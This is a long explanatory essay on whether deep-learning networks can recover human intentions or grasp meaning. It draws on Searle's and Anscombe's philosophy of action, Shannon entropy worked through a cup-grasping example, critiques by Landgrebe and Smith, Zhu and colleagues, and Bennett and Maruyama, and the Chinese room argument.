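# Limits of black-box deep learning for modelling intentions and understanding meaning

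## What the argument claims and the ideas it uses

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which neural networks learn tasks from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Today's systems for recognising images and for translating and generating text use deep learning. Some philosophers, linguists and computer scientists doubt that such networks can capture what people intend when they act or what they mean when they speak.

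Grasping a cup illustrates the reasoning behind the doubt. A person may grasp a cup to drink, to clear the table or to pass it to a neighbour, and up to that moment the three actions can look the same on film. Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of such clips, each labelled "grasping a cup", and it then labels new clips correctly. Because the label fits all three purposes, the network, on this argument, has learned nothing about why the person grasped the cup, and its output leaves a reader as unsure of the purpose as before. The network also has no desires of its own. And because its inner workings are hard to interpret, nobody can check whether it learned more than the label required.

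The parts of this argument come from different writers, and a reader can accept one part while rejecting another. Most of its terms come from the philosophy of mind and action, and the rest come from machine learning and information theory.

### Intentionality and intending

Intentionality means being about something, though most people who first meet the word take it to mean acting on purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sums it up as "aboutness" and gives the example of a belief that it is raining today, which is about today's weather. Hopes, memories, regrets, sentences and pictures have intentionality too. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that every mental state has it and no physical phenomenon does. A mental state can be about something that doesn't exist. People can admire Sherlock Holmes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia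 of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out, whereas Cleopatra could kiss Caesar only if he existed.

Intending is one of many mental states that have intentionality, and it is distinguished by its role in producing action. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's definition of intent as "choice with commitment". For example, someone on a sofa who intends to eat has to find a way to get food and keeps track of whether the attempt is working. That person need not intend every side effect, such as disappointing someone else who wanted the food.

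The difference matters for networks because a state inside a network might be about cups without the network intending to do anything with cups. Recognising that another person intends to drink requires a state about that person's mental state, which philosophers call higher-order intentionality.

### Searle's account of intention

Much of the vocabulary for intentions comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who divides a mental state into a content and a mode. If one person believes that the cup is empty and another hopes that it is, their states have the same content but different modes. Such a state typically has a condition of satisfaction, which is whatever must be the case for the state to be fulfilled. In *Intention and action* (1983), a chapter of his book *Intentionality*, Searle starts from the idea that a belief is satisfied if what it represents is the case, a desire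 if what it represents comes about, and an intention if the agent performs the intended action. He presents this only as a first impression, and goes on to complicate it for intentions.

Beliefs and intentions also differ in whether the mind should match the world or the world should match the mind. If someone believes that a cup is full and it is empty, the belief is mistaken. If the same person intends to empty the cup and it stays full, the intention is unfulfilled but not mistaken. Searle says that beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, and that desires and intentions have a world-to-mind direction of fit. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already given an example of this difference in *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if the basket does not match the shopping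 list, the shopper has made the mistake, whereas if it does not match the detective's list, the detective has.

Intentions also differ in when they occur. A person who decides this morning to phone a friend tonight has a prior intention. Many intentional acts are unplanned, such as waving an arm or reaching for a cup in mid-conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the distinction between prior intention and intention-in-action, often credited to Searle, as a refinement that such acts call for. An intention-in-action is present during the act itself and causes and guides the movement. Joëlle Proust (2012), in *Action*, lists as one of the innovations of Searle's theory that it treats acts without a prior intention as intentional and as sharing part of the structure of planned ones.

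*The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on Searle, gives "trying" as the nearest everyday word for an intention-in-action. In Searle's account, deliberation leads to a prior intention, which causes an intention-in-action, which causes the bodily movement. Searle leaves gaps between these steps. A person can weigh up the reasons and still not decide, can decide and never try, or can give up halfway through a long undertaking such as writing a book.

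Searle adds a causal condition to his simple parallel. An intention to raise one's arm meets its condition of satisfaction only if that intention itself makes the arm go up. Searle therefore calls intentions causally self-referential. Desires are less demanding, as Mikhail Kissine shows with the example of someone who merely wants a glass of water. That desire is fulfilled no matter how the glass gets to them.

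The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* quotes a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson that shows why the clause about causes is needed. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen. His want and belief caused the result he wanted, yet he did not let go intentionally, because he never chose to let go. On Searle's scheme, his nerves loosened his hands without any intention-in-action.

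Other philosophers locate the fault a little differently. Harry Frankfurt and his followers ask what happens during the movement instead of what came before it. An agent who lets go on purpose guides the movement, and would release his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky. Someone who loses his grip from nervousness makes no such adjustment. This difference could help an outside observer. One film of the accident and one of a deliberate release could look identical, but the two men would behave differently if the circumstances changed, so a difference that no single film reveals could still show up across many.

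In *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, McDowell (2011) questions whether a prior intention and an intention-in-action are two separate things. He considers a pedestrian who means to cross the street when the light turns green. On Searle's account, as McDowell presents it, the prior intention starts at that moment to generate new intentions, whose objects are the leg movements. McDowell finds it more natural to say that the prior intention persists and becomes the intention-in-action when the light turns green, and that its object is still crossing the street.

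This sounds like a quarrel for specialists, but it changes what a network would have to find in the cup clip. If the intention at work in the grasp has only the closing of the fingers as its object, then an observer who identifies that intention still does not know whether a drink will follow. If McDowell is right, the intention at work in the grasp already is the intention to drink, and whoever identifies it has identified the purpose. (Searle does allow that people do one thing by means of another, as when they turn on a light by moving a switch, so his account need not shut the purpose out altogether.)

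### One act under many descriptions

Anscombe noticed a further difficulty with writing down "the" intention in an action, which is that an act can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. In her example, a man working a pump handle is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. These all describe the same activity, but he may know that he is pumping water without knowing that he is poisoning anyone. Similarly, a person who picks up a cup to drink closes her hand on it intentionally and also leaves fingerprints on it, but she usually doesn't leave them intentionally.

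Anscombe sorts the descriptions by asking "Why?" in a special sense that requests a reason for acting. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question. Someone who replies "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a different "Why?", since the reply explains the event without giving a reason for doing it.

Even a complete account of the facts may not always settle whether an act is intentional. Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison, does not care either way, and pumps because he is paid to. For Anscombe, "I was only doing my job" is not the kind of answer that makes the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, says that he poisons the household intentionally, though he does not intend to. Two careful people who know all the facts could therefore label the same scene differently.

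She also denied that when we call an act intentional, we are reporting an extra feature attached to it at the time. She thought an act is intentional because of the order of means and ends that answers to "Why?" reveal, and that a description of what a man is doing is often a good statement of what he intends. An observer therefore has less to miss on her account than on Searle's. Searle holds that a particular mental state causes the movement, so an observer can identify the movement correctly and still be wrong about the state.

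### How a network learns

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn input numbers into output numbers. In training on labelled data, each example pairs an input with the answer the network should give, such as a clip of the hand with the label "grasping a cup". The weights start out more or less random, so the early answers are poor. For this clip, the network might give "grasping a cup" a probability of 0.6 and "waving" 0.4. A formula called the loss turns the error into one number. A common choice is $L = -\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label. Here the loss is about 0.74. It would be zero if the network had given the correct label a probability of 1.

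The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \partial L / \partial w$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. On the next pass the network might give the correct label 0.62. After millions of such steps it labels most of its training clips correctly and, if the training has gone well, most new clips too.

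Self-supervised training uses this same cycle of prediction, error and weight change but doesn't need people to write labels. A language model receives the beginning of a text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the right answer is the token that comes next in the text. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an action or a reply and receives a score rather than a right answer. The training program then changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a game, an automatic check on code, or people who rate the replies. Developers of large language models generally use self-supervised training first, then training on examples of good replies, then reinforcement learning. An argument about labelled examples therefore needs an extra step to apply to these models.

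Of the two shopping lists, a classifier's label resembles the detective's, because it is wrong whenever it doesn't match what happened. A system trained to bring about high scores looks, at least superficially, more like the shopper. Much of the dispute about networks and intentions is over whether that similarity goes any deeper.

Critics often add that networks are black boxes. *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that in engineering, the term means a device whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot know. A neural network fits this definition imperfectly, since its engineers can print out every weight but don't understand what the weights do together. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) attributes this to the complex interactions between the layers of artificial neurons, which defeat analysis even when the parameters and connections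 are known. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) uses the term in a milder sense, to mean that the results are not easy to explain. The choice of sense matters because a network can be opaque to its users but less so to a researcher with the right instruments.

### Measuring uncertainty

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave uncertainty a unit in 1948. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain one is among several possibilities:

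$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possibility. Before someone tosses a fair coin, heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5 and the entropy is exactly 1 bit, the most that two possibilities allow. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten it is about 0.47 bits. For a coin with two heads it is zero.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces, on average, uncertainty about another:

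$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ before learning $Y$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss that the listener can't see. If the witness is right nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the report, so the report provides about 0.53 bits of information. A witness who guesses at random provides no information, while one who is always wrong provides a full bit if the listener knows that the witness is always wrong.

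A message can be informative on average even if it sometimes increases uncertainty. In the bent-coin example, where the witness is right nine times in ten, a call of "tails" leaves the listener giving heads and tails equal chances, because tails and a mistake were equally unlikely. The listener's uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1. Over many tosses, the calls still reduce uncertainty by an average of about 0.21 bits each. One confusing output from a network is therefore weak evidence that its outputs are uninformative.

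The purpose of a grasp corresponds to the coin, and the network's output corresponds to the call. The complaint that the output leaves people no less uncertain about the purpose then becomes the quantitative claim that the mutual information between output and purpose should be zero, or close to it.

### Three claims and a premise about opacity

The argument about the cup contains three claims: a network trained on labelled examples cannot recover the intentions of the people whose actions it processes, the network has no intentions of its own, and its outputs do not reduce anyone's uncertainty about what an action or utterance means.

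None of these claims entails another. A thermometer reading reduces a nurse's uncertainty about a fever, but the thermometer doesn't understand fevers or intend anything. Similarly, a network might pick out the people who are about to drink without having any aims itself. A robot might have aims, in whatever sense machines can have them, and be very bad at working out anyone else's. The claims do depend on each other when language is involved, since *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* notes that understanding what people say means understanding their intentions to a certain degree.

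To test whether a network can recognise a person's intentions, an experimenter has it watch the person's behaviour and name the purpose, then compares its answer with independent knowledge of what the person was trying to do. The scenes have to include similar movements with different purposes, because otherwise a network could pass by recognising the movement alone. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) describes one such test, IntentBench, which combines cartoon scenes of a kind developmental psychologists use with ambiguous situations from real life. The paper also lists rival accounts of how people manage the task, including inverse planning, which means inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible. A good score would count against the claim that networks cannot recover intentions, but it would not show whether a network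 does anything like inverse planning.

Whether a network has intentions of its own is harder to test, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point and adds that there may be no fact about which combination a system really has. Observers watching a dog near unattended food at least have a fair idea of what it wants, but with a language model they are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs. In a pure conversation they also cannot compare what the model says with its other actions, because it takes none.

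Loose use of the word "intention" adds to the confusion. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) suggests showing human operators the nearer and more distant "intentions" of an automated system, so that they feel more in control. This is a proposal about useful explanations, and the paper expressly leaves aside how an artificial sense of intentionality might arise. Evidence of intention in Searle's sense would have to be a state inside the network that represents an outcome, causes the output and keeps guiding it towards that outcome. Searle would not accept even this as enough if it rested on the program alone. In the Chinese room argument of *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), a person carries out a program without gaining the relevant intentionality. For him, intentionality depends on the causal powers of the brain, so no measurement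 of the program could establish whether a system has it.

Evidence that the network's output reduces uncertainty about meaning would come from comparing how unsure people are with and without it. What people already know matters as much as the output. Someone who has watched the clip of the hand learns nothing from the label "grasping a cup", while someone who hasn't seen it learns a fair amount. The comparison also needs a list of candidate meanings and an independent record of which one the speaker had in mind. Without that record, a fluent but false answer would look like a success, because a reader who trusts it becomes more certain.

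Unlike the three claims, the premise that the network is opaque is there to block the reply that a network might have learned more than its labels required. That reply is hard to establish if nobody can look inside the network. But opacity also makes the critic's case harder to establish. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* observes this about transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. If nobody can analyse what a transformer has learned, nobody can show by analysis that it lacks the abilities that meaning requires.

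Researchers have two main ways to test how opaque a network is. One is to train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen property, such as the purpose of a grasp, from the network's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). The other is a causal intervention, in which they change one of those activations and check whether the output changes as they expected. The intervention is the stricter test, since a probe can find information that the network never uses.

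## The case that labels leave out intention and meaning

Training changes a network's weights only to lower its loss, so it doesn't teach the network to tell two clips apart if the difference between them never affects the loss. The case against labels starts from this fact, and critics add different premises to it. Some hold that answers alone omit the background people use to find meaning, or that action labels omit the action's purpose. Others hold that a system that has learned only the right answers has no reasons for giving them.

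### Learning from inputs and outputs alone

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, call the usual method "agnostic" deep learning. Engineers supply pairs of inputs and outputs, and the network estimates which output is most likely for a given input. The network starts with no knowledge of the task or the situations in which people perform it. The method works well for filtering spam, because millions of people have sorted their emails and have a motive to do so carefully, so similar emails get similar labels. It works badly for predicting the price of oil, which bears no consistent relation to the political and economic events that precede it.

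Language is also a bad fit for deep learning, because the training pairs contain only the sentence and the answer. Landgrebe and Smith define meaning as the relevance that people attribute to what they perceive, for what they think and do, and people bring a great deal of knowledge to a sentence, some of it innate. In their example "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow", "it" is the mouse. If "slow" is changed to "quick", "it" is the cat, and a reader works this out from knowing about predators and prey. In another of their examples, from January 2019, Google Translate rendered a German sentence about ordering a man called Mehl to run as "We have ordered flour to run", because *Mehl* is German for flour and the network had seen too few surnames without a title.

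They are wrong to describe the Transformer, the 2017 translation network whose design today's language models inherit, as squeezing each sentence into a single list of 1,024 numbers and so losing the relations between its words. It gives every token its own list. A mechanism called attention works out how relevant each word is to every other, as Riva, Mantovani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Psychomatics*. The Transformer did lack the surrounding text, because its trainers gave it one pair of sentences at a time. Engineers can supply that text without giving up on deep learning.

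Landgrebe and Smith propose writing the missing background down instead. They combine statistical models with formal logic and ontologies, which are structured descriptions of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Their main example is a program that checks German repair bills for car windows. It translates a bill into logical formulae, finds the repair standard that applies, deducts items that don't match the standard, and passes anything it can't interpret to a person. By their own figures, its error rate is below 0.3%, compared with 0.5% for the best human checkers. However, the program has an advantage that a listener in ordinary conversation lacks, because everybody knows what a repair bill is for before reading it.

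### Purposes that the label omits

In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) make a similar complaint about computer vision. They say the field has turned most of its problems into classification, with a huge labelled dataset for each narrow task. A classifier can report what is in a picture and where, but not why it is there. Their example is also a cup. A person may reach for one to fill it or to clean it, and the movement can be identical. They call intentions "dark", along with function, physics, causes and preferences, by analogy with dark matter, which physicists can't observe and have to infer from visible matter. For example, a viewer who sees an upside-down ketchup bottle infers that somebody wanted gravity to bring the ketchup to the opening.

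Zhu and colleagues write at one point that intentions are completely dark and that pixels do not represent them. If this were literally true, people could not recognise intentions in a film either, since they get only pixels from it. The examples support the weaker claim that a film contains clues to a purpose, which viewers need background knowledge to use. One study they describe used surveillance video so poor that objects such as a food truck and a vending machine were hard to make out. The researchers assumed that people take the shortest available path to something that meets a need, and used a model to infer from people's paths where they were heading and what sort of thing was there.

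Their notion of intention is also looser than Searle's. They treat it as a passing state such as thirst or tiredness, but a thirsty person can still pick up a cup to pass it to a neighbour.

Their remedy is "small data for big tasks", meaning a single system with common-sense knowledge of causes, physics and goals that would handle many problems after seeing few examples. A small program gives some idea of what built-in knowledge can do. Synakowski, Feng and Martinez (2020), in *Adding Knowledge to Unsupervised Algorithms for the Recognition of Intent*, set out to separate intentional from unintentional movements with no training data at all. Their program follows a body's centre of mass and computes its mechanical energy, which for a body of unit mass is

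$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + gh$

where $v$ is its speed, $h$ its height and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If the energy rises, as when someone pushes off for a jump, the program counts the movement as intentional. If the body moves under gravity alone, it counts the movement as unintentional, unless the fall follows directly from the body's own push. When none of these rules applies, the previous verdict stands. Synakowski and colleagues report results comparable to those of several systems that did learn from labels.

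But built-in knowledge can leave out purpose as completely as a label can. The program only classifies whether a movement was intentional, so it would give the same output for grasping a cup to drink, to clear the table or to pass it to someone. Under the energy rule, it would also classify a person's jump at a loud bang as intentional.

### Right answers without reasons

People can usually explain what they were trying to do, but black-box models can't. Bennett and Maruyama (2021) suggest in *Intensional Artificial Intelligence* that this is because the models have no rationale to report.

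They contrast a mimic, which learns the decisions that succeed, with an agent that learns what the decisions are for. Let $G$ be the set of all acceptable outcomes of a task. An "extensional" solution lists the members of $G$ one by one, as a list of every possible game of chess would. An "intensional" solution states the condition they all meet, as the rules of chess do. (The word has an "s" and comes from the philosophy of language. It does not mean "on purpose".)

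A learner sees only part of $G$. If it just stores that part, it cannot handle new cases. It can instead look for the weakest condition that still picks out the right outcomes, meaning the one that adds least to what the examples require. If the examples are representative, that condition will also cover cases the learner has never met. For instance, a table of sums for single digits has 100 entries but doesn't include 12 + 7, while the rule for adding and carrying gives every sum in the table and 12 + 7 as well. Bennett and Maruyama conclude that a mimic and an intentional agent may perform equally well but need different numbers of examples to do so.

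They apply the distinction to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo was given the rules of Go and learned to judge which moves were promising. In their view, it had a rationale for treating a move as legal, but only correlation for treating it as good. This seems too harsh. AlphaGo preferred moves that it estimated were more likely to lead to a win, which is a kind of reason, even if nobody can put the estimate into words.

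There is a bigger gap between knowing a rule and having a purpose, because someone can know what checkmate is without wanting to checkmate anyone. Bennett and Maruyama account for this by saying that an agent has an intention only when it pursues the condition as a goal, and they propose giving agents drives comparable to hunger and pain. Words would then acquire meaning for the agent as a dinner bell does for a hungry animal, by helping it predict what it needs. In 2021, all they had to support the idea was a prototype that solved string-prediction problems and binary addition.

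The inference that a system has no reasons because it can't report any is also weak. Infants reach for things on purpose long before they can say why.

### The cup example in numbers

Suppose that someone films people picking up cups, and that half of them intend to drink, a quarter to clear the table and a quarter to pass the cup to a neighbour. (These figures, like the others in the example, are invented.) An observer who knows the proportions but has not yet seen a clip is uncertain about the purpose by

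$H = -(0.5 \log_2 0.5 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25) = 1.5$ bits.

The label "grasping a cup" fits all three purposes, so it removes 0 bits.

The film may contain information about intention that the label leaves out. Zhu and colleagues note from research on robots that a hand can grasp a mug by its handle or its body, and that the best choice depends on the task. Suppose that people take the handle with a probability of 0.8 if they intend to drink, and 0.2 if they intend to clear the table or pass the cup. Handle grips will then make up half of all grasps, because $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. The probability that someone who takes the handle intends to drink is the share of clips that show a drinker holding the handle divided by the share that show anyone holding it, which is $0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8$. The other entries are calculated in the same way.

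| What the observer has seen | Drink | Clear | Pass | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grip yet | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 bits |
| A grip on the handle | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 bits |
| Another grip | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.52 bits |

Each kind of grip occurs half the time, so on average 1.22 bits of uncertainty remain and the observer gains 0.28 bits. A grip elsewhere on the cup leaves the observer very slightly less certain than before, but it still changes the best guess. An observer who guesses from the grip is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for one who always guesses "drink".

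If a network is trained on the same clips with the label "grasping a cup" as its target, the right answer is the same however the hand holds the cup, so a network that ignores the grip can reach as low a loss as one that uses it. If the target is the purpose, a network that ignores the grip can't get its average loss below 1.5 bits, while one that uses it can get down to 1.22. Training a network to predict the purpose therefore tends to strengthen the weights that carry information about the grip to the output.

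A network trained on the label may still retain some information about the grip, even though the label doesn't require it, because the shape of the hand helps to distinguish grasping from waving. A probe could test whether it does.

Labelling purposes costs money, and labellers may disagree with one another. The network could instead be trained to predict what happens next in the film. If the drinkers raise the cup to their lips, the clearers carry it to the sink and the others hold it out to a neighbour, the network can gain the same 0.28 bits from the grip without anyone labelling intentions. Interruptions make the next action harder to predict from the grip. If the phone rings in one clip out of five, regardless of the purpose, and the person puts the cup back down, the gain falls to 0.22 bits, so the grip is still useful.

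The general condition is that the cue has to say something about the target that the rest of the input doesn't. If $G$ is the cue, $T$ the target and $R$ the rest of the input, training gives the network a reason to use the cue when

$I(G;T \mid R) > 0.$

This quantity is zero for the label "grasping a cup", but it is positive for the purpose or the next event unless something else in the clip already reveals the answer.

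Predicting a person's next movement is different from understanding its purpose. Zhu and colleagues draw on psychological work that separates associating actions with their effects from reasoning about goals, and associations may be enough for prediction. A network could learn only that people tend to raise a cup to their lips after grasping its handle. If the cup turned out to be empty, someone who wanted a drink would probably go and fill it, but that association alone gives no reason to expect this.

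The remaining 1.22 bits of uncertainty come from the limited input, since a human observer who saw only the grip would be just as uncertain as the network.

### When the answer is the next token

Landgrebe and Smith's description still formally fits large language models, because the preceding text is an input and the next token is an output. But the label "grasping a cup" summarises the clip and omits whatever the labeller thought irrelevant, whereas the next token is part of the text itself. After "She took the cup by the handle and", the continuation depends on what the woman meant to do, so a model that uses clues to her purpose will predict it better.

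Training a model to predict the next token therefore does not leave out intention in the way that training on labels can, at least where the later text depends on the person's purpose. Elsewhere, inferring the purpose would not improve the model's predictions. Writers also seldom mention which part of a cup someone held, so a language model may have much less evidence about grips than a network that predicts film.

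Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2019 that a network can connect smoking with lung cancer but can't determine what kind of connection it is, though they conceded an exception if the training material itself refers to that relation. They thought that preparing such material for every subject would be hugely expensive. The exception matters more now because language models train on ordinary text, which is full of statements about what causes what and doesn't need to be annotated. The cat and mouse example is similar. If the story goes on to say which animal was slow, a model that correctly identifies what "it" refers to will have a lower loss. This answers the complaint that language models' training data leave out causes, though it doesn't show that the models reason well about them.

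Text also preserves many relations among the things it describes. Riva and colleagues give the example of a system with rules that put "extra small", "small", "medium" and "large" in order, which can conclude from the words alone that a small apple is smaller than a large one. But they think language models lack the experience of having a body and living among other people. A person needs to tell a friendly dog from a dangerous wolf, and language alone can't guarantee that the two words are applied to the right animals. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller go further and deny that a system could learn meaning from text alone, but their objection is to text and doesn't depend on whether networks are trained on labels.

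### When the answer is a score

Reinforcement learning is a harder case for the critics, and Landgrebe and Smith partly exempt it. They accept that it can outperform people at Go and at shooting games, where a program can generate its own training material by playing. They limit the exemption to games and similar situations, and say that no such situation involves natural language. Since 2019, developers have made parts of language use more like a game by automatically scoring the code and mathematics that a language model writes. The exemption now applies to more tasks, though ordinary conversation has no comparable check.

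A score, like a label, can leave out a purpose. If a kitchen robot watches people pick up cups and loses points only for bumping into them, their purposes are mostly irrelevant to its score. Suppose instead that it earns a point for offering the right help, such as a jug to someone who wants a drink or a tray to someone clearing the table. With the probabilities above, using the person's grip as a cue would raise its success rate from 50% to 60%, so training would favour using it.

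Zhu and colleagues worry instead that most reinforcement learning systems don't learn explicit causal relations and so have trouble applying what they know in new surroundings. They describe a virtual escape room in which a player pushes levers to open a door, then moves to a room that looks different but has the same pattern of causes. A player who has learned only which levers worked in the first room has to start again. The same could happen to the robot in a house where the cups have no handles.

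### The argument from mathematical impossibility

A broader argument would apply to every kind of training. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) observes that people use language to shape and realise their intentions, and infers that the ways they use it may vary without limit. It argues that a machine could have a counterpart of human intentions only if people first described those intentions mathematically, which it says current mathematics cannot do. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare the best possible machine imitation of a mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the real weather only in part. The second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), still holds that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons.

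If this is right, better training targets won't fix the networks, and the argument about labels is irrelevant. The weakest part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is its requirement for a description in advance. Engineers use training for tasks they don't know how to describe, and the first spam filters learned to catch spam before anyone had a complete theory of it. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a trained network is a mathematical model, and only a partial one. But a partial model may be enough for the cup example. A weather forecast makes people less unsure about whether it will rain without reproducing the weather, and a network could similarly infer from a grip that someone probably wants a drink without emulating that person's whole mind.

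### Arithmetic then and now

Bennett and Maruyama argued that language models lack a rationale, and part of their evidence was an arithmetic mistake by OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. The model solved $x + 4 = 10$ correctly, but given $x + 40000 = 100000$, it answered 50,000 instead of 60,000. They concluded that it had not understood arithmetic and that its rationale, if it had one, was mere correlation. This description of language models is out of date. Current models solve such equations routinely, and the strongest work on research mathematics.

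If the failure was evidence against understanding, the later success must be some evidence for it. On Bennett and Maruyama's own scheme, a system that solves unfamiliar equations with numbers of any size can't be relying on memorised sums. It must have something closer to the rule, unless its training data included the test problems or near copies of them.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that rising benchmark scores do not show that language models are acquiring general capabilities, and that recent audits of the testing methods seriously undermine the claim that they do. An audit that finds flaws in a test is a good reason to discount a score on it. It is a weaker reason to discount a model's proof that mathematicians have checked, although one proof doesn't establish a general capability either.

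Bennett and Maruyama argue that an outside observer can tell a capable mimic from an intentional agent only by how quickly each one learns, so accuracy is not the decisive test. Learning speed is hard to judge in a language model because it has already processed an enormous amount of text before it is given a new task. If it needs only three examples, it may have inferred the purpose of the task, or its training text may have included hundreds of similar tasks.

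Mathematics is a poor test of whether a model understands other people's intentions, because the solution to an equation is the same whoever asks for it. A pupil stuck on her homework and a teacher checking an answer key might type in the same equation, but the pupil needs an explanation and the teacher needs only the solution. A perfect score in algebra would not show whether the model can tell which of them is asking.

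## The case that meaning needs intentions a network cannot have

Better training targets can lead a network to use clues to a person's purpose, but some philosophers and linguists think this would still not be understanding. They believe meaning depends on mental states that training cannot give a network. Searle's objection is the oldest, and also the broadest because it applies to every program, whatever data it uses.

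### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story of this kind, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but such a program could answer that he didn't, because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that the machine literally understood the story.

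Searle tests the claim by imagining that he does the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room, where he receives three batches of Chinese writing. An English rule book tells him how to match the symbols by shape and which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. After a while his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and from outside they look as competent as his answers to questions about English stories. But he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either.

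Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, reduces the argument to four lines, which in slightly expanded form are:

1. Syntax (rules that deal with symbols only by their form) is not sufficient for semantics (what the symbols mean).
2. Programs are purely formal.
3. Minds have contents, such as the belief that it is raining.
4. Therefore programs are not minds.

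Nearly everything depends on the first line, and the room is there to support it.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do every calculation in his head. The system would then be a part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that a subsystem in his head does, Searle replies that it has only rules about which squiggle follows which, whereas the English-speaking part of him knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He adds that a stomach can also be described as processing information, yet nobody thinks it understands anything.

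This answer assumes that the man would know about any understanding his calculations produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes two cases that make this less obvious. Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", meaning a person who follows written instructions and need not know that they concern chess. If that person memorised the program and won games, it would be odd to say that nothing was playing chess. The philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. Even if the neurons thought only in Chinese, together they might produce a man who understood only English. The ignorance of whoever carries out the steps is therefore weak evidence about whether the whole system understands. Searle is right, though, that the systems reply gives no reason beyond the good answers to believe in the extra understanding, and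 whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute.

In the robot reply, from Yale, the computer has a camera, arms and legs. The reply is more relevant now than it was in 1980, because developers train models on images and film as well as text, and use some of them to control robots. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply already accepts that understanding takes more than handling symbols, since they add causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. However, if the man's lack of understanding in the original room doesn't show that the whole system lacks it, his ignorance of the camera doesn't show that the robot lacks it either.

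Schank's programs followed rules that people had written, whereas a neural network learns its weights. Bishop thinks the difference is irrelevant. In the simple artificial neuron he describes, the inputs $X_i$ have weights $W_i$, and the neuron fires if

$\sum_i X_i W_i + b \geq 0$

where $b$ is a further adjustable number. A person with enough paper and patience could do this sum for every neuron in a network without knowing what any of the numbers stood for. Searle had already considered a program that simulates the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron. He replaced it with a man who opens and closes valves in an elaborate set of water pipes, and denied that the man, the pipes or the two together understood Chinese.

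In Bishop's version of the story, Searle is told a joke in Chinese. He can follow the rules and give a suitable response, but he won't find the joke funny, though he would in English. For Bishop, this shows that understanding has a felt component that the room lacks. Whether understanding has to be felt is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle himself later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness, and that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support the change. Someone who separates understanding from feeling could hold that a program understands Chinese and feels nothing.

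Bishop also attributes mistakes by real systems to a lack of understanding. One network classified a specially altered toy turtle as a rifle from every angle tested, and Twitter users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. This evidence fits awkwardly with Searle's Chinese room, where the man inside gives perfect answers. If a system can lack understanding and still make no mistakes, then how well a chatbot performs is not evidence for or against Searle.

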